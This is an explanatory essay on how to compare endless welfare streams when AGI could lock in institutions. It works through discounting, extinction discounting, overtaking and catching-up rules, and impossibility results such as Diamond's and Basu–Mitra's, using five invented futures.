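# How to compare futures without end when AI could lock them in

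## What lock-in is, and why adding up welfare fails when the future has no end

People who build or govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, may have to decide whether to use it to fix good but imperfect institutions in place for a very long time, perhaps for ever. Holding off would mean worse years while people argue about what a good society is, but it would give them a chance of something better afterwards. Choosing well would require comparing futures that may never end, and economists and philosophers have disagreed about how to do that at least since Frank Ramsey wrote on the subject in 1928.

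Both courses have defenders. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", which MacAskill describes in an essay for the research group Forethought as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. Delay of this sort is the widely held view, according to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), but it means losing some bargains that benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. The companion piece, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, gives the example of insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract made before lightning strikes the house, but not from one made afterwards.

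### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. These are roughly the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition, and so does a case in which many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

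They are most concerned about global value lock-in. This happens when many different values could at first have won the support of powerful actors, but later all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for institutions to pursue fixed values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

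Ord earlier defined lock-in by whether anyone could still change the key aspects of a civilisation's future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this because it requires saying who counts as able to do what, which is hard when some of the agents were built to dislike certain changes. They concede that their own definition puts a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess in the same category as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

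In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state with no way out. In some of the central cases, rulers could change their society at any time but never will. Defining a locked-in state instead as one that persists may leave out a society that can only cycle between boom and bust forever, which never stays in one state but has very few trajectories open to it. The first definition also sets no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

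MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, if we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be. If either the United States or China became the dominant power after someone built an aligned superintelligence, that event would qualify even if the winner's system of government changed dramatically over the following centuries. MacAskill guesses, without offering a calculation, that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. For comparing futures, it matters little whether we say "lock-in" or "persistent path-dependence", as long as we recognise that an early event can settle how good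 all the later periods are.

### Welfare streams and five invented futures

To compare such futures, economists divide time into periods, such as a year or a century, and give each period a number for its total welfare. The sequence of these numbers is called a welfare stream. Zero means that the period is as good as one in which nobody exists, and a negative number means that it is worse.

A welfare stream leaves out who gets the welfare, which can matter a great deal. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* describes an infinite line of immortal people who all start out happy. Each day, the next person in line becomes sad and stays sad forever. On any given day, only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks splendid if we count by days. Yet each person is happy for a finite time and sad for an infinite one, which makes the same world look dreadful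 if we count by persons. Carlsmith would count by persons, but anyone who writes down a welfare stream has already chosen to count by time.

The five streams below are invented, and the numbers are small so that the reader can check every comparison by hand.

| Future | Welfare in each period | One way to picture it | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 in every period | Good but imperfect institutions, fixed at once | Infinite |
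| Reflect | 2 for ten periods, then 7 for ever | Hard years of deliberation, then something better | Infinite |
| Cycle | 10, then 0 and 12 alternating for ever | Endless boom and bust | Infinite |
| Short | 100 for fifty periods, then nothing | A brilliant civilisation that dies out | 5,000 |
| Growth | 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit | A poor start and improvement that never stops | Infinite |

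Early and Reflect represent the opening choice in its simplest form. Reflect oversimplifies by making success certain, when people who delay a lock-in would have only a chance of reaching 7. Cycle has the same long-run average as Early, 6 per period, but spreads welfare very unevenly.

### Why plain totals fail

The obvious way to rank streams is to add them up. The most straightforward argument for giving priority to the far future does just that: as Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, set it out, the argument rests on a theory of value that is additive, impartial and risk-neutral. Additive means that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the values of the lives or events in it. Impartial means that every location in space and time has the same weight. (Risk neutrality concerns gambles, which do not arise while each future is certain.)

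Adding up welfare works well when there is a known last period. Over a trillion periods, Early totals 6 trillion and Reflect totals 7 trillion less 50, so Reflect is better by 1 trillion less 50. Without a last period, both sums grow past every finite number. A constant 6 per period for ever and a constant 7 also both have infinite totals, so we can't use their totals to prefer the 7, although it is better in every period. If we rank the futures in the table by their totals, Short comes last with 5,000 and the other four tie. A future with only a thousandth of a unit per period for ever would tie with those four.

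Someone who cared only about totals would also have to be indifferent to finite losses, because Early's total would still be infinite if we removed all the welfare from its first million periods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this result "infinitarian paralysis" and thought that any theory that adds up welfare must either solve it or be rejected. Carlsmith is less worried by it, since we can ask how much welfare an act adds instead of how large the total is. To do this, we subtract one stream from the other, period by period, and add up the differences. The lost million periods then count as a loss of 6 million, and 7 for ever is better than 6 for ever by 1 in each period.

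This is an improvement, but it does not cover every case. Subtracting Early from Cycle in each period gives 4, −6, 6, −6, 6 and so on. The running total alternates between 4 and −2 forever.

The sum of infinitely many numbers can also depend on the order in which we add them. Carlsmith imagines a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add one +2 for each −1, the total rises without limit, but if we add one +2 for every three −1s, it falls without limit, even though the people are the same. Welfare streams avoid this difficulty because time supplies an order. But the order of the periods may then affect the ranking, and someone who wants to treat all periods equally will want a reason for that.

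We don't know how far any of this applies to the actual future. Carlsmith notes that, on current science, the speed of light and entropy appear to keep our causal influence finite, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect even the most stable institution to end when usable resources run out. But Carlsmith replies that nobody can reasonably give the infinite case a probability of zero. Even if the future will end at some remote, unknown date, it is awkward for a ranking to depend on that date, and treating the future as endless is one way to avoid this.

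### Conditions on a ranking

Since adding up welfare does not settle how to rank endless futures, theorists usually write down conditions that a sensible ranking should meet and ask which rankings meet them. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) state the standard versions of these conditions in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*.

Under Strong Pareto, one stream is better than another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. So 7, 6, 6, 6, … is better than 6, 6, 6, 6, …, even though it is better only in the first period. The condition is hard to dispute, but it does not rank any two of the five futures, because each is better than every other at some time and worse at another.

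Anonymity is the condition that swapping the welfare of two periods doesn't change how good a future is. So 100, 6, 6, 6, … is exactly as good as 6, 100, 6, 6, …, and repeated swaps allow any rearrangement of finitely many periods. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, distinguish this finite anonymity from strong anonymity, which also allows rearranging infinitely many periods at once.

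Strong anonymity contradicts Strong Pareto, though it may look like finite anonymity applied consistently. Suppose one stream has a 1 in every fourth period (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...) and another has a 1 in every second period (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), with 0s elsewhere. Each contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so one is a rearrangement of the other and strong anonymity makes them equally good. But the second stream is better in every fourth period and never worse, so Strong Pareto ranks it higher. Carlsmith reports that most people who see the conflict give up strong anonymity. From here on, "anonymity" without an adjective means the finite kind.

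Stationarity is the condition that adding the same first period to two streams does not change their ranking. If 7 for ever is better than 6 for ever, then 2 followed by 7 for ever is better than 2 followed by 6 for ever. The condition is appealing in practice because people who rank the remaining plans afresh after a shared first period will agree with the ranking they made at the start.

Stationarity also limits how much further we can extend anonymity. Let *u* be 12, 0, 12, 0, … and let *v* be 0, 12, 0, 12, …. These may seem equally good. Suppose they are. If we put a 12 in front of each, stationarity implies that the results are equally good too. But 12 followed by *v* is *u*, so *u* is as good as 12 followed by *u*. Since *v* is 0 followed by *u*, 0 followed by *u* must also be as good as 12 followed by *u*, which Strong Pareto rules out. Anyone who calls the two alternating streams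 equally good must therefore give up either Strong Pareto or stationarity. Jonsson and Voorneveld point out that several economists have noticed this conflict.

The last condition restricts the streams rather than the ranking. Welfare per period is bounded if one finite number caps how good or bad any period can be. Cycle never goes above 12, so it is bounded, while Growth eventually exceeds any cap. Jonsson and Voorneveld assume boundedness, so their theory does not cover streams like Growth. Bounding each period does not bound the total, as Early shows. The word "bounded" also has other senses that are easy to confuse with this one.

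### What no explicit rule can deliver

No formula can give each stream a single score and respect both Strong Pareto and anonymity, provided that the possible levels of welfare are varied enough. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits the proof to Basu and Mitra in 2003. Svensson proved in 1980 that some rankings cover every pair of streams and meet both conditions. But later work showed that nobody can write one down, because the proof that they exist depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians prove an object exists without constructing it. Every rule we can write down must therefore break one of the two conditions or leave some pairs of streams unranked.

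A score is possible under weaker conditions. Dubey and Laguzzi replace Strong Pareto with the requirement that one stream score higher than another if it is never worse and is strictly better in all but finitely many periods. They construct a score that meets this requirement, strong anonymity and stationarity, provided that no subset of the permitted welfare levels is ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). The five futures use only the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which satisfy this condition. The set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not satisfy it.

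When the welfare levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the method counts how many periods each stream spends at the lowest level and ranks the stream with fewer as better. If the counts are equal, it moves up to the next level. If a level occurs infinitely often in both streams, the comparison stops there and the streams tie. A stream of only 0s therefore ties with 0, 12, 0, 12, …, though few people would accept that two real futures like these are equally good.

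The rival rules differ mainly in what they give up. Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, traces most of the impossibility results to the tension between Pareto and anonymity, and lists overtaking, asymptotic and averaging criteria among the responses. Discounting abandons anonymity by giving later periods less weight, and whether Reflect then beats Early depends on how steep the discount is. Defenders of running totals keep anonymity but need to address Cycle and Early, whose totals repeatedly overtake each other. If only the long-run average counts, the ten poor periods in Reflect and the fifty magnificent ones in Short have no weight. People who give priority to the worst periods will object to the zeros in Cycle, and people who put an upper limit on total value may deny that an endless future must be better than Short.

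People also disagree about the facts and the risks. Growth may be impossible, in which case a rule that handles it badly does little harm. An institution meant to last forever may fail after a few thousand years, and then Early no longer gives 6 in every period. Waiting might not lead to 7, so someone has to decide how low the chance of 7 can fall before a guaranteed 6 is better.

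## Discounting later welfare

Economists usually make an endless total finite by giving each period slightly less weight than the one before. They choose a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and value a stream *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, … at

*u*₁ + δ*u*₂ + δ²*u*₃ + δ³*u*₄ + …

This rule is called discounted utilitarianism. The first *n* weights add up to (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). As *n* grows, δⁿ shrinks towards zero, so all the weights together add up to 1/(1 − δ). If every period's value is between −*M* and *M*, the discounted total is between −*M*/(1 − δ) and *M*/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 and Early is worth 600.

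Bounded welfare guarantees a finite discounted total, but some unbounded streams have one too. Growth eventually exceeds any cap, yet its discounted total is 1/(1 − δ)². A stream that started at 1 and doubled every period would have an infinite total for any δ of one half or more. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives an example in which consumption grows by a factor α each period and welfare is consumption to the power *s*. The total is then finite only if δα*ˢ* is less than 1, so discounting has to outpace the growth of welfare.

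### What the discount factor decides

Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − δ gives the constant welfare per period that would be exactly as good as the stream. The table shows this figure for three discounts, where 3% per period means δ = 0.97.

| Future | 3% per period | 1% per period | 0.1% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reflect | 5.69 | 6.52 | 6.95 |
| Cycle | 6.03 | 6.01 | 6.001 |
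| Short | 78.2 | 39.5 | 4.88 |
| Growth | 33.3 | 100 | 1,000 |

In Reflect, the first ten periods carry 1 − δ¹⁰ of the total weight and the later ones carry δ¹⁰, so the stream is as good as a constant 2 + 5δ¹⁰. That exceeds Early's constant 6 only if δ¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, which requires δ to exceed about 0.978. Short is as good as a constant 100(1 − δ⁵⁰). Early beats it only if δ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.94, which requires a discount below about 0.12% per period. At a discount of 1% (δ = 0.99), we would therefore accept ten hard periods to get a better permanent future, but we would also give up any permanent future for fifty brilliant periods.

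Discounting also settles the comparison of Cycle with Early. Cycle's discounted total minus Early's is (4 − 2δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ, so Cycle ranks higher.

These thresholds are per period, so the effect of an annual discount rate depends on how long a period is. At 2% a year, if the periods are years, everything after the ten poor ones has a weight of about 0.82, and Reflect narrowly beats Early. If they are centuries, a single period reduces the weight to about 0.14, and Reflect cannot win. Anyone who proposes a reflection lasting many generations has to reject annual discounts of this size.

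### Koopmans's axioms

The case for discounting need not begin with a taste for having good things early. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, began with conditions that do not mention impatience and proved that they imply it, at least for broad classes of consumption plans. History of Economic Thought Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream does not change its score drastically.
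- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a difference.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of what happens in the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity, as defined earlier.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

To get the discounted sum itself, Bleichrodt and colleagues also require that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. They replace the assumption that there are best and worst streams with two other conditions. Every stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and a stream that is better or worse than a constant one must remain so if we replace its sufficiently remote periods with that constant. Together with stationarity, sensitivity, a mild form of continuity and a complete, transitive ranking, these conditions hold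 exactly when the ranking follows a discounted sum, and only one discount factor fits.

A small example shows where the impatience comes from. A constant stream exactly as good as 7, 6, 6, 6, … would have to be above 6, because the first period matters. Compared with the original stream, a constant 6.01 loses 0.99 in the first period and gains 0.01 in every later one. If all periods have equal weight, the gains offset the loss after 99 more periods and then exceed it without limit. The same happens with any other constant above 6, though the time needed differs, so no constant stream is exactly as good. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the original stream and the constant 6.01 both total 601.

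Discounting gives us a complete ranking that we can write down. The ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and stationarity, and it gives every bounded stream a score. But it violates anonymity, because it ranks 100, 6, 6, 6, … above 6, 100, 6, 6, ….

But someone who rejects discounting can also reject the conditions about the distant future. They can accept that 7, 6, 6, 6, … is better than a constant 6 and worse than every constant above 6. The requirement that sufficiently remote periods never matter much is also close to the claim in dispute. And the axioms are about consumption, and yield a scale of welfare together with the discount factor. If we start with welfare numbers instead, as in the five futures, we need a further reason to add up those particular numbers.

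It's also unclear whether Koopmans meant the result as an ethical claim. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, point out that he set out to describe an individual consumer. But the economist Kenneth Arrow treated the result as a "crushing" answer to people who want to weigh all generations equally.

### Whether a best plan exists

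Discounting also has a more practical advantage, because it can limit how long it is worth waiting to act. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives a single reward when it first acts, worth (*k* − 1)/*k* if that is in period *k*. Without discounting, waiting one more period is always better, so there is no best time to act, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.98, the best time is the eighth period.

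More generally, if welfare is bounded and each period has finitely many options, discounting guarantees that some plan is best, because two plans that contain the same choices for long enough have almost the same total discounted welfare.

There can also be no best plan for dividing a fixed resource. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) attributes to David Gale an example in which an endless series of generations shares a cake that never grows or spoils. Each extra mouthful adds less welfare than the last, which favours equal shares, but infinitely many generations can share the cake equally only if each gets nothing, and that is the worst division. Discounting makes a best division possible by favouring the early generations. If welfare is the square root of consumption and δ is 0.98, the first generation eats about 4% of the cake,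 and each later generation eats about 4% less than the one before.

Still, best plans often exist without discounting. In a later paper that combined a simple model of production with a sum of welfare over time, Koopmans found that zero was the smallest discount rate for which a best plan exists. His model therefore has a best plan when everyone's welfare gets equal weight, but not when a negative rate gives later people more. Whether a best plan requires discounting depends on which plans are available.

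### Ramsey's objection and the replies

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". He was asking how much of its income a nation should save, assuming the community lasts for ever. His objection is easy to appreciate when a lock-in could last for millions of years. If welfare never exceeds 12 and we discount it at 3% per period, all welfare after the first thousand periods is worth less than a billionth of a unit today. Under this discounting, it hardly matters whether the institutions we lock in are good or terrible after that.

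To avoid infinite totals without discounting later welfare, Ramsey measured how far each period falls short of the highest obtainable level of welfare, which he called Bliss, and minimised the sum of the shortfalls. If Bliss is 7, Reflect falls short by 5 in each of ten periods, a total of 50. Early falls short by 1 in every period for ever, so its total is infinite and Reflect is better. If Bliss is 12, both totals are infinite and the method can't compare them.

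Chichilnisky and colleagues discuss two replies by Arrow. His "strong" argument, taken from Koopmans, is that treating all generations equally conflicts with other conditions on a ranking. They answer that the conflict arises only if the ranking must cover every possible stream, and Ramsey had already found optimal plans among a narrower set.

His "weak" argument is that equal weights require too much sacrifice from early generations. Ramsey admitted that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. In his example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. The amount depends partly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, since a rule that accounts for how much poor people lose by saving will require less saving from them. But the numbers in a welfare stream already include that loss. The 2s in Reflect are the welfare of people living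 through hard years, so if we think ten such periods are too much to ask, we need some other reason to give those people priority.

I think discounting is a poor way to protect people, because it favours those who come early, whether or not they are badly off. At 3% it ranks Early above Reflect, but it also ranks welfare of 20 for ten periods followed by 2 for ever above Early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economic version of this problem. In a simple model where production needs both capital and exhaustible resources, the best plan under discounting lets consumption fall to zero in the long run, while without discounting consumption rises indefinitely. The entry also notes that because investment is productive, resources can benefit later people more than earlier ones, and a discount might correct for that advantage. According to the entry, Koopmans advised trying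 out ethical assumptions on plausible economies before treating any of them as sacrosanct.

Ramsey used a constant discount rate in the second half of his paper. He argued that a rate that varied with distance would make generations disagree. If we discounted more steeply over the next fifty years than afterwards, we would compare two distant dates at the lower rate, but people alive at the first of those dates would use the higher one. This is a good reason to keep the rate constant if we discount at all, but it isn't a reason to discount, since a rate of zero is also constant.

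### Discounting for the chance of extinction

Ramsey objected to pure time preference, which gives a life less weight only because it comes later. Chichilnisky and colleagues illustrate it with a rate of 2% a year, at which a life that begins in 35 years counts for about half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins now. They contrast it with two other kinds of discounting. One discounts future consumption because an extra unit may do less good when people are richer, but that is no reason to care less about their welfare. (If climate change makes them poorer, the same reasoning gives their consumption extra weight.) The other accounts for the chance that humanity will die out and future people will never exist.

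The last reason leads to extinction discounting, which weights welfare at each date by the chance of surviving to that date. The hazard in a period is the chance that extinction happens then, given that it has not happened before. The chance of surviving to a date is the product of the chances of escaping extinction in each earlier period. A constant hazard of 1% gives weights of 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the same as pure time preference with a discount factor of 0.99. With these weights, Early has an expected total of 600 and Reflect about 652. Unlike the weights in pure time preference, these are a forecast, and evidence about the hazard can show that they are wrong.

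Chichilnisky and colleagues justify the rule with a thought experiment in which an impartial person chooses a policy without knowing whose life they will live. If the population is finite, they can have an equal chance of being each person. If it is infinite, they can't, because the chances must add up to one, and equal positive chances would add up to infinity while chances of zero would add up to zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore require equal chances on the condition that a person's generation comes to exist. The overall chance of being someone is then proportional to the chance that humanity survives to their time. These chances can add up to one only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If there is also a limit on how good or bad each life can be, the expected total welfare is finite too.

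Their hazards are ones that people can hardly influence, including the brightening sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. But supporters of a lock-in may want it precisely because it would prevent catastrophes, so each plan needs its own survival chances. If locking in Early halves the hazard to 0.5%, its expected total rises to 1,200, far above the 652 for Reflect with a hazard of 1%. The total should also include the welfare, good or bad, of people who live after a regime collapses, since collapse is not extinction.

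### When the hazard falls

So far the hazard has been constant, but a civilisation that becomes safer as it ages will have a falling one. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and halves each period, to 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on. These hazards add up to 2%, and the chance of ever going extinct can't be greater than their sum. The civilisation therefore has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. With a constant hazard of 1%, its chance of lasting even 500 periods would be less than 1%.

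The weights in the first case start at 1 and level off at about 0.98. The expected totals for Early and Reflect are again both infinite. In general, if every hazard is below 100% and the hazards have a finite sum, the chance of surviving for ever is positive and the weights do not shrink to zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the chance of survival approaches zero.

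Even if extinction is certain eventually, the expected number of periods can be infinite. If the hazard after period *k* is 1/(*k* + 1), the chance of reaching period *k* is 1/*k*. This chance approaches zero, but the expected number of periods is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If the hazard is instead 2/(*k* + 2), the chance of reaching period *k* is 2/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and the expected number of periods is 2.

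Hutter studies the same weights, up to a constant factor, as a way to make an agent look further ahead as it gets older. These weights do not satisfy stationarity. Early beats Reflect at the start, but Reflect wins if a civilisation survives the first forty periods and faces the same choice after that. This change in ranking is reasonable here because an older civilisation has a better chance of getting through ten hard periods.

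A small permanent risk would make the total finite again. If we add a constant hazard of one in a million to the halving hazards, Early has an expected total of nearly 6 million, compared with at most 5,000 for Short. But this works only if we are certain that such a risk remains. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that the halving hazards are the only ones, and otherwise expect a constant hazard of 1%. The weights then never fall below about 0.0098, so their sum over an endless future is still infinite.

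Chichilnisky and colleagues do consider an example with a positive chance that extinction never comes. They add a second term to the discounted sum, which values the endless branch by the levels that welfare approaches in the long run. Pure time preference would keep the total finite without this term, however safe the civilisation became. But for those who accept Ramsey's objection to pure time preference, a sufficiently secure lock-in brings back the original problem, with 6 for ever and 7 for ever both multiplied by about 0.98.

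## Comparing running totals

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still compare two endless futures without adding up either one in full. We can compare their running totals at each date and check whether one future eventually takes a lead it never loses. By period 100, Early has reached 600 and Reflect has reached 650. Both totals are finite, every period has the same weight, and we can continue the comparison to any later date.

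### Three rules

Jonsson and Voorneveld set out three versions of this idea. For two streams *u* and *v*, let *D*(*T*) be the total of *u* minus the total of *v* over the first *T* periods.

- Overtaking rule (Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, 1965): *u* is at least as good as *v* if there is a date from which *D*(*T*) is never negative.
- Catching-up rule (David Gale, 1967): *u* is at least as good as *v* if the lower limit of *D*(*T*) is zero or more. In other words, for any positive amount, however small, there is a date from which *u* is never behind by more than that amount.
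- Basu–Mitra rule (Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra, 2007): *u* is at least as good as *v* if there is a date at which *D*(*T*) is zero or more and from which *u* is at least as good as *v* in every single period.

Under each rule, *u* is better than *v* if *u* is at least as good as *v* and *v* is not at least as good as *u*.

All three rules satisfy Strong Pareto, anonymity and stationarity. If *u* is never worse than *v* and is better in period 5, *D*(*T*) is positive from period 5 onwards. Swapping two periods of a stream leaves its running total unchanged once both have passed. Putting the same period at the start of both streams adds nothing to the difference between their running totals.

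The overtaking and catching-up rules give different results only when a lead shrinks towards zero. Compare the stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … with the same stream started one period late, 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …. The first stream's running total leads by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4, and the lead never disappears, so the overtaking rule ranks the first stream higher. The catching-up rule ranks the two as equally good, which seems right, since both add up to 2. The Basu–Mitra rule can't rank them, because the second stream is better in every period after the first. Welfare in the five futures is always a whole number, so a lead can't fall below 1 without disappearing, and the overtaking and catching-up rules give the same results for all five.

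### The five futures

The table gives the period from which the future on the left stays ahead of the future at the top.

| | Short | Early | Cycle | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Reflect | 722 | 51 | 54 | – |
| Early | 834 | – | Never | – |
| Cycle | 833 | Never | – | – |

Reflect falls 4 further behind Early in each of its ten hard periods, which leaves it 40 behind. It then gains 1 per period, draws level in period 50 and leads from period 51. When Short dies out, it is 4,700 ahead of Early, which catches up in period 834. Growth draws level with Early in period 11, when both totals are 66. The overtaking rule therefore ranks Growth first, Reflect second and Short last. Early and Cycle fall between Reflect and Short, but the rule doesn't rank them against each other.

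The Basu–Mitra rule gives the same results, except that it can't rank Reflect against Cycle. Cycle gives 12 in every second period forever and Reflect never gives more than 7, so there is no date from which Reflect is at least as good in every period.

Although Jonsson and Voorneveld assume bounded welfare, Growth causes no difficulty here, because the definitions use only totals up to a date.

The dates in the table do not affect the ranking. A future ranks higher as long as it overtakes the other at some date and stays ahead, so any permanent gain outweighs any finite sacrifice. Suppose deliberation took a million periods at a welfare of 2 and led to 6.01 for ever. That future would be 4 million behind Early when deliberation ended and would need another 400 million periods to catch up, yet the overtaking rule ranks it higher. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the better institutions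 last that long.

### Why long finite plans might guide endless ones

The economist William Brock argued for the overtaking rule in 1970. As Jonsson and Voorneveld report his argument, decisions about endless plans should be consistent with decisions about finite plans that are long enough. They use a relaxed version of his condition, which compares two streams, *u* and *v*, after replacing everything beyond period *n* with zeros. If the shortened *u* is better than the shortened *v* for every *n* beyond some point, then the whole of *u* should be at least as good as the whole of *v*.

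If a rule depends only on the differences between two streams, we could replace the zeros after the cut-off with any other numbers without changing the result, as long as both streams got the same ones. So the zeros need not mean that everybody dies at the cut-off.

Brock's condition suits people who don't know when the future will end. Early beats Short over every horizon of 834 periods or more, so a planner who is confident that civilisation will last at least that long does not need to know how much longer it will last. The condition is plausible for endless plans because it extends to them a verdict that we would already have reached for every sufficiently long finite plan. The Basu–Mitra rule fails even the relaxed version. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, … is better than its late-starting copy at every cut-off, but the rule does not rank the two complete streams.

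Neither Cycle nor Early is better over all long finite horizons. Cycle's lead alternates between 4 and −2, so which one is better depends on whether the horizon is odd or even.

### Unranked does not mean equally good

It would be a mistake to treat Cycle and Early as tied. Suppose Cycle's first period is worth *x* instead of 10. Cycle's lead over Early then alternates between *x* − 6 and *x* − 12. If *x* is 12 or more, Cycle is never behind, so the overtaking rule ranks it higher. If *x* is 6 or less, Early is never behind, so it ranks higher. For every value in between, the rule gives no ranking.

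So Early is unranked against both a Cycle that starts with 7 and one that starts with 11. If unranked futures were equally good, both versions of Cycle would be as good as Early, and therefore as good as each other. But the one that starts with 11 is better by Strong Pareto.

This is a problem for planners who think they may choose freely between unranked plans. They could swap the Cycle that starts with 11 for Early, and then swap Early for the Cycle that starts with 7. Neither swap breaks the rule, but the planners end up with a worse plan than the one they started with. They can avoid this by never accepting a plan worse than one they have already given up, but then what they may choose depends on what they were offered before.

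A rule that lets the discount shrink towards zero does rank Cycle above Early, as the next section explains. It must still leave other pairs unranked because of the impossibility results in the first section.

### Why no score can work

Peter Diamond proved the first result of this kind in 1965, as *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) recounts. He let welfare in each period be any number from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between two streams by their largest gap in any period. He proved that no complete ranking can be continuous and satisfy both anonymity and Strong Pareto. Continuity means that small changes in the streams, measured by this distance, don't make the ranking jump. A discounted total can be continuous because it violates anonymity.

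The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson observed that, for endless streams, continuity expresses a value judgement as well as a technical condition. On Diamond's measure, 6.01 for ever is very close to 6 for ever, though the gap between their running totals grows without limit. The overtaking rule ranks 7, 6, 6, 6, … above a constant 6 but below any constant stream greater than 6, however small the difference. This break in continuity comes from giving equal weight to infinitely many periods, so people who want equal weights have a reason to give up continuity.

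Giving up continuity does not help if we want a score. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) showed that the impossibility remains without it, even with only two possible levels of welfare.

The proof shows that a score would need more room than the number line has. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, …, and assign one to each period. Each threshold between 0 and 1 then defines a stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is below the threshold and a 0 in every other period. A threshold of 0.3 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ….

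Raising the first 0 in the 0.3 stream to 1 gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. By Strong Pareto, the improved stream must have a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores. By anonymity, we can move the extra 1 from the first period to the second without changing the score, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The 0.5 stream has a 1 wherever this one does, and infinitely many more, since infinitely many fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Its score must be higher still, so the whole gap for 0.3 lies below the gap for 0.5.

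The same reasoning works for any two thresholds, so every threshold has a gap of its own and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as thresholds. But we can list all the fractions one after another, and Georg Cantor proved that nobody can do this with all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are more thresholds than fractions, so the score can't exist.

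Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) use the same technique in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* to show that weakening Strong Pareto somewhat does not remove the problem. They also point out that without a score, planners can't find the best policy with the usual methods for maximising a quantity under constraints. Accepting the gaps in the overtaking rule doesn't help either, because Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no score preserves even the comparisons the rule does make.

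### A complete ranking that nobody can consult

A ranking can be useful without a score. For example, we can rank pairs of numbers by the first number and use the second only to break ties. If the numbers can take any value, no single score reproduces this ranking, but anybody can apply it. So the lack of a score would matter less if we could use one of the complete rankings that Svensson proved to exist.

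His 1980 proof, which covers welfare levels from 0 to 1, relies on Szpilrajn's lemma, a theorem that lets us extend an incomplete ranking to a complete one without reversing the order of any pair already ranked. If the incomplete ranking leaves Cycle and Early unranked, some extensions put Cycle higher and others put Early higher, and we can't use the lemma to choose between them.

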